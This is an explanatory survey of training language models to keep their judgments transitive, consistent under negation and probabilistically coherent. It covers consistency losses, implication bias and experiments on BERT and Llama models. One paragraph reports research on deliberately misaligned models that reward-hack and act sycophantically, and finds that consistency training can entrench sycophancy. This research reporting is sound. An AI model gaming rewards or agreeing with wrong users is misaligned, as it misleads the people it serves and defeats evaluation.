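# Training language models for transitivity, negation and probabilistic coherence of their judgments

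## Transitivity, negation and probability as demands on a model's answers

People use large language models to compare documents, judge whether statements are true and estimate how likely events are. The models' answers to separate questions often contradict each other. A model may prefer summary A to summary B, B to C, and then C to A. It may agree with both a statement and its negation, or give a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. Since 2019 researchers have tried to train models to avoid such contradictions, mostly by adding a penalty for them. It remains unclear whether this training leaves a model with one ranking or one set of beliefs from which all its answers follow, or fixes only the logical patterns and wordings that appeared in the training material.

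### How a model learns to answer

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To write, it draws one word from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A researcher can get a judgment from the model by putting a question with two options into the prompt and either letting the model write a reply or comparing the probabilities of the two words that would name the options. Written replies to the same question can differ between runs because drawing a word involves chance.

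A language model's output depends on its parameters, or weights, and most current models have billions of them. Training adjusts the weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from what the trainer wants. In pretraining, the first stage, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next in the text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good responses.

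Fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of computing resources. Low-rank adapters reduce this demand. *Post-training*, another chapter of the same textbook, explains that the trainer freezes the original weights and trains only small new matrices. The model adds the product of two thin matrices to a large frozen one. A frozen matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of width 8 hold 65,536 in total.

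Reinforcement learning trains a language model without needing example answers to copy. The model writes an answer, a reward function scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) counts reinforcement learning from human feedback among the earliest and most influential forms of this approach. This method first trains a separate reward model on people's preferences between answers, then uses the reward model's scores to train the language model.

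Whatever the method, researchers test the result on held-out data, meaning examples they kept out of training. How much those differ from the training examples matters a great deal.

### The three demands

Transitivity applies to pairwise judgments, in which a model says which of two items is better, earlier or larger. If a model places the fall of Constantinople before Columbus's first voyage, and the voyage before Luther's theses, it must place the fall of Constantinople before the theses. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measures transitivity by drawing random sets of items, for example five per set, and calculating the share of sets whose judgments contain no cycle.

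A transitivity score can mislead unless the judgments are also order-invariant, meaning that the answer stays the same when the two items in the question are swapped. If a model always picks the first item, and the experimenter lists every pair according to one fixed order of the items, the answers will be perfectly transitive but will only reproduce the experimenter's order. When Liu and colleagues had the open model Mistral-7B compare summaries, 95.1% of its five-item sets were free of cycles, but it kept its judgment after a swap on only 59.9% of pairs, where random answers would give 50%.

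Negation consistency requires a model to give opposite answers to a question and its negated form. A model that accepts "Constantinople fell before 1500" has to reject "Constantinople did not fall before 1500". When comparing two events, it has to name different events in answer to "which came earlier?" and "which came later?". The probabilities it assigns to a statement and its negation have to sum to one.

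That last requirement is the simplest case of probabilistic coherence. A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution over the possible outcomes yields all of them. A forecaster who gives 0.3 to rain and 0.7 to no rain meets the negation requirement because the two sum to 1. If the same forecaster also gives 0.4 to rain with strong wind, the set is incoherent, because rain with strong wind cannot be more probable than rain.

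*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing language models for coherence with a theorem by Bruno de Finetti that connects coherence to betting. The test treats each stated probability as the price at which the forecaster will buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. If the forecaster gives 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain, a bettor can sell it both tickets for 1.20. Exactly one ticket pays, so the forecaster loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book can be made against it. A linear program can find the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked.

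### Why ordinary training does not compare answers

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace many contradictions to the form of the usual training objectives. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to input $x$. Supervised fine-tuning looks for the weights that achieve

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

and reinforcement learning for those that achieve

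$$\max_\theta \sum_{x} \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\text{reward}(x, \hat y)\right].$$

Both are sums over single inputs. No term contains two questions at once, so no term can change because two answers clash.

Two models can have the same supervised cross-entropy loss even when only one is coherent about negation. Suppose a true statement is labelled "true" and its negation "false". One model gives the statement a 0.8 probability of being true and the negation 0.2, so it puts 0.8 on the correct label both times. Another gives the statement 0.64 and the negation 0, so it puts 0.64 and 1 on the correct labels. The losses are equal because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 × 1, but the first model's probabilities for the statement and its negation sum to 1, as coherence requires, and the second's sum to 0.64.

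If training reduced the loss on both questions to zero, the contradiction would disappear, because the labels are consistent. Pres and colleagues accept that consistency can emerge this way when the model is flexible enough and the data are broad enough. But no dataset contains every question along with its negation, its reversal and everything that follows from it. Where labels are missing, the ordinary objective does not directly constrain the model's answers.

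Their alternative scores a group of answers jointly. A function $\phi$ takes several related questions with the model's answers and returns, in the simplest version, 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they do not. Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1,\dots,x_n,\,y_1,\dots,y_n)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary objective and $\lambda$ sets how much consistency counts. With its sign reversed, the second term is a consistency loss, which grows as the answers contradict each other. For many rules nobody has to know the right answer to compute it. To see that "A over B, B over C, C over A" is a cycle one needs no facts about A, B or C.

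The same convenience makes the consistency term risky to use alone. A model that gives probability 0.5 to every statement satisfies negation consistency perfectly, and a model that ranks everything alphabetically satisfies transitivity, order invariance and negation consistency, though neither model's answers depend on what is true. Pres and colleagues therefore want to keep the ordinary objective alongside the consistency term, or else constrain the model to stay close to its earlier behaviour. A training term that ties some answers to known truth is an anchor, and how well a method is anchored turns out to matter as much as which consistency rule it uses.

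### Counting the patterns for five items

Five items form 10 pairs. Each pair has two possible answers, so there are 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways to answer all of them. A ranking fixes every answer, and five items have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 rankings. A model that answered by coin flips would therefore produce a ranking 120 times in 1,024, or about 12% of the time. (Liu and colleagues print the number of patterns for K items as 2<sup>K</sup>. That would be 32 for five items, fewer than the rankings; the exponent should be the number of pairs.) The chance rate depends heavily on the number of items:

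| Items | Pairs | Answer patterns | Rankings | Acyclic by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 11.7% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

A transitivity score of 80% is barely better than guessing on sets of three but far better than guessing on sets of five.

If a model's answers follow the ranking A, B, C, D, E except that it puts E above D, they still form a ranking, with the last two items swapped. That ranking may be false, but it contains no contradiction. If the one reversed answer instead puts E above B, the answers contain two cycles of three items: B over C, C over E, E over B, and the same with D in place of C. A transitivity test therefore can't detect a single mistake between neighbours, but a mistake between distant items produces several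 violations.

Longer cycles need no separate test if the model has answered every pair, because ruling out cycles of three rules them out too. Let W be an item with the most wins, and suppose some item X beat it. X must also have beaten every item Y that W beat, since otherwise X over W, W over Y and Y over X would be a cycle of three. X would then have all of W's wins plus its win over W, which contradicts W having the most. So nothing beat W, and it can go at the top of a ranking. Repeating the argument with the remaining items produces a full ranking that agrees with every answer the model gave.

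The condition that the model answers every pair is essential. If it puts A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A, but does not compare A with C or B with D, there is no cycle of three, yet no ranking fits its answers. Five items contain only 10 triples, but a hundred contain 161,700, so a training run will usually cover only a sample. The proof does not show whether the model will answer consistently on the remaining triples, because that depends on how well the training generalises.

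### What a cycle costs

The classic argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) opens with an academic who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C) to A for the pay, an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) to C for the prestige, and A to B, again for the prestige. For a $20 bribe each time, the dean exchanges the academic's contract A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

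An academic who knew the three offers in advance would avoid ending up back at A with less money. Once holding B, the academic would pay to get A back, so taking B leads to an outcome worse than keeping C. The academic should therefore make the first trade and stop there.

*Money-Pump Arguments* answers this with a version that puts the payment first. The dean announces three offers, to be made in order: keep contract A for $20, take B for free, and take C for free. Accepting any offer closes the deal, and refusing all three leaves the academic with A at no cost. At the last offer, the academic would take C, preferring it to A. Knowing this, the academic would take B at the second offer, since they prefer B to C. The first offer is therefore a choice between A minus $20 and B, and the academic prefers A by enough to pay. Foresight thus leads the academic to pay $20 for a contract they could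 have kept for free.

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, notes that critics have disputed both the claim that cyclic preferences make someone exploitable and the claim that being exploitable makes someone irrational. Mongin also notes that the classic argument applies only to cycles of strict preference. It does not apply to someone who is indifferent between A and B and between B and C but prefers A to C. That gap matters less for a language model that has to pick one item from each pair, because without ties every failure of transitivity is a cycle.

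The money-pump argument is hardly needed for factual comparisons. If a model answers that A happened before B, B before C, and C before A, at least one of the three answers is false. Cycles also cause a practical problem in sorting. Software that sorts items with a model as the judge saves time by asking about some pairs and inferring the others through transitivity, so if the judgments contain cycles, the final order can depend on which pairs it asked about.

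### Consistent and still wrong

Removing the contradictions does not make the answers true. Andrews points out that a model that satisfies every axiom of rational choice has well-defined beliefs and aims, but both "could be terrible". Coherence also differs from calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. A forecaster who gives a desert a 90% chance of rain every day and a 10% chance of no rain is coherent but badly calibrated.

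Experimental evidence suggests that the worry extends to behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, first fine-tuned open models to misbehave in controlled ways, then applied seven methods that push a model to agree with itself. Reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task, fell in 63% of runs. Sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user who is wrong, fell in only 25% of runs and rose in most. The sycophancy test used small arithmetic claims, such as a user proposing 8 as the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (it is 6). Africa and Mani think the results differ because tricks for gaming a score vary from one attempt to the next, while agreeing with the user is the same simple policy every time, so pushing the model to agree with itself strengthens that policy.

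Their methods enforce agreement across samples, phrasings and internal activations, and none of them penalises cycles or bad probabilities. The models were also deliberately misaligned, and sycophancy barely rose in versions that had already been instruction-tuned. The results are a reason for caution about consistency training in general, more than evidence of what training on logical rules would do. Still, a penalty on cycles only measures whether a ranking contains one, so it would be odd to assume that it improves the ranking.

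### A ladder of tests

Pres and colleagues hope that consistency training will generalise, much as instruction tuning teaches models to follow instructions in formats they never saw, but they report no experiment on this. To test it, a researcher could fine-tune a model on "Which city has more inhabitants, X or Y?", penalise every cycle in its answers, and then ask it questions increasingly unlike the training material.

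The easiest test uses new items in the trained wording, here cities absent from training. Success shows that the model did more than memorise answers, but little else, since a model following the alphabetical rule would also pass. A sharper variant trains the model on A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then tests it on the other six pairs, whose answers all follow from those four. A model that fails has stored the four comparisons without learning the order they imply.

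The next test changes the wording, either by asking "Is X more populous than Y?" or by swapping the cities in the original question. Andrews points out that a model may answer the same formal problem differently when the words or their order change, and suggests putting several phrasings into one batch so that contradictions between them count as violations. If each wording yields a consistent ranking but the rankings disagree, the training has produced several rankings instead of a single one underlying all the answers. If the rankings agree, that is good evidence that the model hasn't just learned a trick tied to one sentence.

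Testing a model on a rule it was not trained on is the most direct way to check whether its answers come from one underlying ranking or probability distribution. If its answers to "which city is larger?" all came from one ranking, it would give the reverse answers to "which city is smaller?" without training on that question. Likewise, if its forecasts came from one probability distribution, they would satisfy every probability rule, including those it was not trained on. Failure on the held-out rule suggests that the model learned the trained rule as a pattern. Liu and colleagues saw something like this. Training on comparisons that formed a consistent ranking made a model more transitive, but its handling of negated questions improved only after they added negated comparisons to the data. A single failure is weak evidence, however, because the model may have a ranking and misread the word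 "not". Success is also weak evidence if the trained rules already imply the held-out one.

A model trained on questions about cities can also be tested on a new subject, such as the lengths of films. A ranking of cities should contain no information about films, so success would suggest that the model has learned to answer consistently in general. The model could fail this test and still have a good ranking of cities.

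The test farthest from training uses a new kind of task, such as estimating each city's population separately or sorting twenty cities at once. If one ranking underlies the pairwise judgments, the separate estimates should reproduce it. Success would be the strongest evidence from any of these tests, because the training penalties never applied to answers in these forms. Failure is harder to interpret, because sorting twenty names makes demands that comparing two does not, and the model may make mistakes for that reason alone.

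At every level, the improvement needs to be measured against a model that had similar training without the pressure towards consistency. When Africa and Mani fine-tuned models on the models' own answers without selecting for agreement, reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs. If they had only compared models before and after consistency training, they would have attributed this drop to consistency.

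## Turning a logical rule into a loss: sentence pairs in 2019

Pres and colleagues' consistency term needs a function that turns several answers into one score. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) had already shown how to derive such functions from logical rules, and tested the method on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Decisions about different pairs constrain one another. For any three sentences P, H and Z, if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z.

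Models often broke this rule. One predicted that "John is on a train to Berlin" entails "John is traveling to Berlin", and that the second sentence contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", but did not predict that the first sentence contradicts the third. A classifier built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, scored about 90% on a standard test of the task. Yet in about 46% of the cases where it predicted that P entails H and H contradicts Z, it did not predict that P contradicts Z.

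### Replacing logical words with arithmetic

The classifier gives each ordered pair of sentences three probabilities that sum to 1: $e(P,H)$ for entailment, $c(P,H)$ for contradiction and $n(P,H)$ for neutral. A small change in the weights rarely flips a label, so a rule that is either obeyed or broken gives training no direction to follow. Li and colleagues therefore replace each logical word with an operation on probabilities. If A has probability $a$ and B has probability $b$:

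| Logical form | Value |
|---|---|
| not A | $1-a$ |
| A and B | $ab$ |
| if A then B | $\min(1,\ b/a)$ |

Logicians call an operation that stands in for "and" in this way a t-norm, and multiplication is the product t-norm. The entry for "if" follows from the t-norm. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) gives the general definition, in which the value of "if A then B" is the largest number $z$, up to 1, for which "A and $z$" does not exceed $b$. With multiplication, that number is $b/a$, capped at 1. The rule holds completely when B is at least as probable as A, and its value shrinks as B's probability falls further below A's.

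Another common translation treats "if A then B" as "not A, or B", which gives $1-a+ab$. Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, point out that "if A then A" is always true, but this formula gives it only 0.75 at $a = 0.5$, while the quotient gives 1. The quotient also trained better models when labels were scarce. With 1,000 labelled images of handwritten digits, classifiers that learned the sums and products of two digits purely from logical rules reached 88.0% accuracy with the quotient and 76.9% with the other formula.

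Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, had already trained on similar rules, but they took the smaller of $a$ and $b$ as the value of "A and B" instead of their product. Only the smaller number then receives a training signal. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, compare four logics that assign numerical values and find that only the product version gives a training signal to both parts of "A and B".

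Requiring a rule to hold for every example means joining all the examples with "and", so the value for the whole dataset is the product of the values for each example. The last step is to take the negative logarithm, which turns this product into a sum with one term per example. An example that fully satisfies the rule adds 0.

Ordinary training turns out to be a special case. A human label amounts to the rule "if true, then the label is Y". The premise "true" has probability 1, so the rule's value is $\min(1, y/1) = y$, the probability the model gives to the correct label. Taking the negative logarithm and summing gives

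$$L_{\text{label}} = \sum -\log y,$$

which is the cross-entropy loss. Labels and consistency rules thus enter the training in the same units. They differ in one respect that matters later: nothing the model does can make the premise of a label false.

### Symmetry and transitivity

Contradiction runs both ways: if P contradicts H, then H contradicts P. Joining the two directions with "and" gives

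$$\min\left(1,\frac{c(H,P)}{c(P,H)}\right)\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{c(P,H)}{c(H,P)}\right).$$

One factor is always 1 and the other is the smaller probability divided by the larger. The negative logarithm is therefore

$$L_{\text{sym}} = \left|\log c(P,H) - \log c(H,P)\right|.$$

If the model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 with the sentences in one order and 0.2 with them reversed, the rule's value is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and the loss is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 produce the same loss, even though the model would not label the pair a contradiction in either order. Because the loss depends on the ratio of the probabilities, not on the predicted labels, it was above zero for more than 97% of the pairs in the first pass through the training data.

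The rule covers only contradiction, because entailment can hold in only one direction: "the girl plays with a ball" entails "the girl plays", but not the reverse. Training a model to ignore sentence order altogether can lower its performance on tasks where order matters, such as entailment. *Striking a Balance* (2022) describes a consistency loss that had this effect, though it also made models' judgments of paraphrases more stable when the sentences were swapped.

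The transitivity loss concerns three sentences and four rules:

- If P entails H and H entails Z, then P entails Z.
- If P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P contradicts Z.
- If P is neutral to H and H entails Z, then P does not contradict Z.
- If P is neutral to H and H contradicts Z, then P does not entail Z.

The third rule holds because H cannot be true without Z. If P ruled out Z, it would also rule out H, and then P would contradict H instead of being neutral to it. Three pairs with three possible labels each allow 27 combinations, and the four rules together exclude six.

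For the first rule, the premise has the value $e(P,H)\,e(H,Z)$, so the loss is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \log e(P,H) + \log e(H,Z) - \log e(P,Z)\bigr).$$

The other three rules have the same form, and the transitivity loss is the sum of the losses for all four. Suppose P is "the girl plays with a red ball", H is "the girl plays with a ball" and Z is "the girl plays". If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to P entailing H and 0.8 to H entailing Z, the "if" part of the rule has a value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the model assigns only 0.3 to P entailing Z, the whole rule has a value of 0.3/0.72, or about 0.42. The loss for this rule is the negative logarithm of that value, about 0.88.

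Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 treats the two judgments as independent, which probability theory does not require. For the probabilities to be coherent, the third entailment only has to reach 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The gap is wider when both judgments are at 0.5, because any probability for the third is then coherent, yet the loss pushes it up to 0.25. The loss is a workable stand-in for the logical rule, but zero loss is not the same condition as probabilistic coherence.

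### What the losses changed

Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SNLI and MultiNLI, two large collections of human-labeled sentence pairs. They then fine-tuned it again with the labels and the consistency losses together, giving each loss its own weight. For a control model, they used only the labels in the second round.

The symmetry loss used the labelled pairs with their sentences swapped, plus 100,000 unlabelled pairs of image captions. The transitivity loss used 100,000 unlabelled triples of captions, drawn at random from within a topic. Minervini and Riedel had searched for sentences that would make their model break the rules as badly as possible. Li and colleagues avoided that search by using random captions. However, few of the triples were informative, because the transitivity loss was above zero for only 7% to 12% of them in the first pass.

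A separate set of 100,000 caption triples, and pairs taken from them, served as the test. The global violation rate is the share of all test examples that break a rule. The conditional rate counts only examples where a rule's premise holds, such as pairs that the model labels a contradiction in at least one order. With all the labelled data, the averages over three runs, in per cent, were:

| Training | Symmetry violations, global / conditional | Transitivity violations, global / conditional | Accuracy, SNLI / MultiNLI |
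|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 19.3 / 59.7 | 4.5 / 15.2 | 90.3 / 84.0 |
| + symmetry loss, swapped labelled pairs | 6.2 / 28.1 | 3.0 / 11.6 | 90.3 / 84.1 |
| + symmetry loss, caption pairs | 1.4 / 26.8 | 1.3 / 6.3 | 90.5 / 84.3 |
| + transitivity loss, caption triples | 1.1 / 25.5 | 0.6 / 4.2 | 90.2 / 84.2 |

More labels did little for consistency. A model trained with all the consistency losses but only 1% of the labels broke the symmetry rule on 7.8% of pairs, compared with 19.3% for the control trained on every label. The consistency losses hardly changed accuracy, partly because Li and colleagues chose the weights of the losses by accuracy alone and rejected larger weights that lowered it.

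Training on swapped pairs from the labelled collections reduced violations on captions the model had never seen, so the effect extends to new sentences. Question wording was not a factor, since the classifier receives two sentences and no question.

Later models start out more consistent, although their scores are hard to compare because the test sentences differ. In *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an off-the-shelf inference model on short answers to the same question and found that its entailment judgments were transitive 97.0% of the time and its contradiction judgments were symmetric 92.8% of the time. In *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025), large language models judged pairs of mathematical sentences, and about one contradiction in ten was still not labeled a contradiction when the two sentences were swapped.

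The table also contains something close to a test on a held-out rule. In the third row, the model's only consistency training was for symmetry, yet its transitivity violations fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. Symmetry does not imply transitivity, so logic alone cannot explain the drop. But when swapped labelled pairs were the only consistency data, transitivity violations rose from 2.1% to 3.0% as the labelled data grew from 1% to the full set. Li and colleagues suspect a mismatch in vocabulary between the labelled sentences and the captions. Another possible explanation for the overall improvement is that the model had become reluctant to answer anything but "neutral".

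### Satisfying a rule by denying its premise

In the example of the girl and the ball, training can remove the loss either by raising $e(P,Z)$ from 0.3 to 0.72 or by lowering $e(P,H)$ from 0.9 to 0.375, since 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3. The second change makes the model consistent by undoing a correct judgment. Minervini and Riedel had already noted that their loss reaches its minimum when the premise is false.

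He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, call this tendency implication bias and show it in a toy case. A small network had learned the colours and shapes of simple objects. After further training with only shape labels and the rule "if blue, then circle", it stopped calling anything blue. Most of the objects were neither blue nor circular, but each of these still slightly lowered the probability of blue. The researchers' remedy gives less weight to examples whose loss is already low.

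They used the formula $1-a+ab$, which rewards lowering $a$ even when $a$ is already small. The quotient is less prone to this because its training signal disappears once the premise is no more probable than the conclusion, as *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (2020) explains. When the premise is more probable, the quotient still pushes the premise's probability down.

Li and colleagues introduced the conditional violation rate to detect this, and published the counts of predicted labels. In one run, the BERT baseline labelled 26,803 of the 100,000 test pairs a contradiction in at least one order. Of those, 16,091 were violations, labelled a contradiction in only one order. After training with all the losses, the counts were 5,327 and 1,302. Violations fell to about a twelfth, mostly because about a fifth as many pairs received any contradiction label. The rest of the drop came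 from better agreement between the two orders in the remaining pairs. Pairs labelled a contradiction in both orders, which broke no rule, also fell, from 10,712 to 4,025. The share of neutral labels rose from 60% to 84%.

For symmetry, then, the improvement is partly real. For transitivity, the overall conditional rate flatters the method, because it pools four rules that behaved very differently. The rates for the same run, in per cent, were:

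| Rule | Global, before → after | Conditional, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| entails, entails → entails | 0.7 → 0.2 | 16.0 → 15.1 |
| entails, contradicts → contradicts | 1.8 → 0.2 | 49.6 → 46.5 |
| neutral, entails → not contradicts | 1.2 → 0.2 | 9.0 → 1.8 |
| neutral, contradicts → not entails | 1.0 → 0.1 | 9.3 → 4.8 |

The first two rules require a definite conclusion, and when their premises held, the model broke them almost as often as before. The global rate for the second fell mainly because its premise held in only about 0.4% of triples, down from about 3.6%. The last two rules only forbid a label, so a model can obey them by answering "neutral" about P and Z even when the premise holds. This also weakens the evidence for transfer from symmetry to transitivity. A shift towards "neutral" could have produced much of the improvement in the model with symmetry training alone, and Li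 and colleagues do not give separate rates for that model.

Li and colleagues report that without any labels, the two consistency losses can shift every prediction to "neutral", which breaks none of the rules. Labels prevent this. A consistency rule also doesn't specify which of two conflicting answers should change. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) wanted a model's verdict on whether a conversation violates a whole set of rules to match its verdicts on the individual rules. They trained Gemma-4-31B to adjust the overall verdict to fit the individual ones, but they consider the reverse equally valid and argue that developers should make the choice explicitly.

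Denying a premise is sometimes correct. Van Krieken and colleagues discuss a model that reports a non-black raven, against the rule that all ravens are black. Most things are neither black nor ravens, so the model is more likely to be wrong about the object being a raven than about its colour. Similarly, two random captions on one topic will often be neutral to each other, and some of the contradictions that BERT stopped predicting were probably false. The captions were unlabelled, so the experiment cannot show how many. The steady accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI offers limited reassurance, because those tests contain the three labels in roughly equal numbers. Li and colleagues doubt that the roughly 7,000 neutral examples in the tests can represent the vast range of unrelated sentences.

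Asai and Hajishirzi (2020), in *Logic-Guided Data Augmentation and Regularization for Consistent Question Answering*, also used the rules to write new training questions with known answers. For example, from the facts that a tsunami makes the wood moister and that moister wood weathers more, they derived the question of whether a tsunami leads to more weathering, along with its answer. On WIQA, a set of questions about cause and effect, the extra questions cut rule violations from 12.0% to 6.0%. Adding a consistency loss cut them to 5.8%, while the loss alone cut them only to 11.4%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the loss had fewer related questions to work with when used alone. But a model cannot satisfy a derived question by denying the premise, because the label fixes the answer.

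## Training models to answer a statement and its negation consistently

The BERT classifier sorted sentence pairs into three classes, but later language models can answer directly whether a statement is true. In *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) report that Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to "Is an albatross not an organism?". They fine-tuned smaller Llama models to avoid such contradictions and call the results LoCo-LMs. They trained one version on negation, one on implication and one on both, so the versions can be compared to see how training on one rule affects the other.

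### The chance that two answers obey the rule

The prompt asks whether a fact is true and tells the model to answer only "yes" or "no". The probability of "yes" as the next word then counts as the probability the model gives to the statement. Call it $p$, and call the probability for the negated statement $q$. The negation rule allows two combinations: the model accepts the statement and rejects its negation, or the reverse. Calanzone and colleagues add up the probabilities of the permitted combinations and take the negative logarithm:

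$$L = -\log\bigl[p(1-q) + (1-p)q\bigr].$$

Suppose the model assigns probability 0.8 to "an albatross is a bird" and 0.6 to "an albatross is not a bird". The rule permits two combinations: only the first statement is true, with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, or only the second is, with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. These sum to 0.44, so the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the model sampled the two answers independently from these probabilities, they would satisfy the rule 44% of the time.

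The same method, known as the semantic loss, works for any rule built from "and", "or", "not" and "if". It multiplies probabilities as if the answers were independent, much like the product t-norm of Li and colleagues. But it adds up the probabilities of the permitted combinations of answers instead of translating each logical word, so equivalent ways of writing a rule always give the same loss.

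A model can have a low semantic loss without being probabilistically coherent. Probabilities of 0.8 for a statement and 0.2 for its negation are coherent, but their loss is 0.39, because independent draws of the two truth values would contradict each other 32% of the time. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.2 are incoherent, since they sum to 1.15, yet their loss is only 0.26. The loss reaches zero only when the model is certain that one statement is true and the other is false. That suits settled facts, such as those about albatrosses, but it would be a bad way to train a model to forecast the weather, where it should often be uncertain.

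The formula also favors the answer the model was surer of, whether or not it is true. When $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0.6, lowering $q$ by 0.01 raises the sum by 0.006, while lowering $p$ by the same amount raises it by only 0.002. Once $q$ drops below 0.5, the loss starts to push $p$ up. If nothing else affected them, $p$ would end at 1 and $q$ at 0.

The combined version prevents this by adding known facts. Each training example has a premise ("an albatross is a bird"), a conclusion ("an albatross can fly") and the negations of both. The rule requires the premise to have its recorded truth value, the conclusion to follow from it, and each negation to get the opposite answer. When the premise is true, only one combination of the four answers is permitted, and the loss becomes

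$$-\log p_1 - \log(1-q_1) - \log p_2 - \log(1-q_2),$$

where 1 marks the premise and 2 the conclusion. This is ordinary cross-entropy on four labelled statements. The logic has done its work by supplying three of the labels, much as in the derived questions of Asai and Hajishirzi. Only when the premise is false does a pure consistency term remain, because the conclusion may then be true or false as long as its negation gets the opposite answer.

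### Training on one rule and testing on another

The main training data came from BeliefBank, a collection of simple facts and general rules such as "if something is a bird, it is an animal". Calanzone and colleagues trained on facts about seven entities, including an albatross, a computer and a daffodil. They tested on 12,636 facts about 85 other animals and plants. The scores below are averages over four prompt formats. Factuality is an F1 score, which is high only if the model accepts most true statements and few false ones. The implication column gives the share of rules the model obeys when it accepts the premise. Random guessing would score 0.50 on negation.

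| Model | Negation | Implication | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| with worked examples in the prompt | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| with step-by-step reasoning | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| fine-tuned on labelled facts | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| LoCo, negation only | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| LoCo, implication only | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LoCo, both | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
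| Llama-2-70B, untrained | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The implication-only model provides the cleanest test on a held-out rule, and it failed. It classified plain facts about unfamiliar animals almost perfectly, but gave the same answer when the statement contained "not". Its negation score fell from 0.34 before training to 0.01. If its answers had come from one set of beliefs about the animals, it would have rejected "a penguin is not a bird" because it knew that a penguin is a bird. Liu and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with preference questions.

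Transfer from negation to implication was no better, with the implication score falling from 0.45 to 0.14 after negation training. Factuality also fell, from 0.27 to 0.22, in the table by Calanzone and colleagues, although they list a gain in factuality and describe most of the effects across rules as positive.

The combined model did much better, with a negation score of 0.85 on the seven training entities and 0.82 on the 85 new ones. It also improved on the reverse form of implication (if an albatross is not an animal, it is not a bird), from 0.47 to 0.84. Calanzone and colleagues did not train on that form, but it follows from the two rules they did train on, so it hardly counts as a held-out rule. The method also worked on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, where negation consistency rose from 0.42 to 0.80.

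It is less clear how much the semantic loss contributed to this, because the fine-tuned baseline saw only plain facts, about 90% of them false, and no negated statements. A fairer control would use ordinary fine-tuning on the same derived facts and their negations, which is equivalent to using the semantic loss when the premises are true. An earlier experiment with Macaw, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, also suggests that ordinary fine-tuning can do as well when its training data include many of the conclusions. When both methods trained only on the facts that serve as premises, the semantic loss scored 0.99 on implication and ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.72. When they trained on a random 75% of all the facts, which included many of the conclusions, both scored 0.98.

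### Changing the answer words

The averages hide large differences between prompt formats. The four formats ask the same question and differ only in the two words the model may use to answer. Calanzone and colleagues alternated between two formats during training, and the scores suggest that these were true/false and yes/no. Negation consistency on the 85 test entities was:

| Llama-2-7B | true / false | yes / no | correct / incorrect | right / wrong |
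|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| LoCo, negation only | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LoCo, implication only | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| LoCo, both | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

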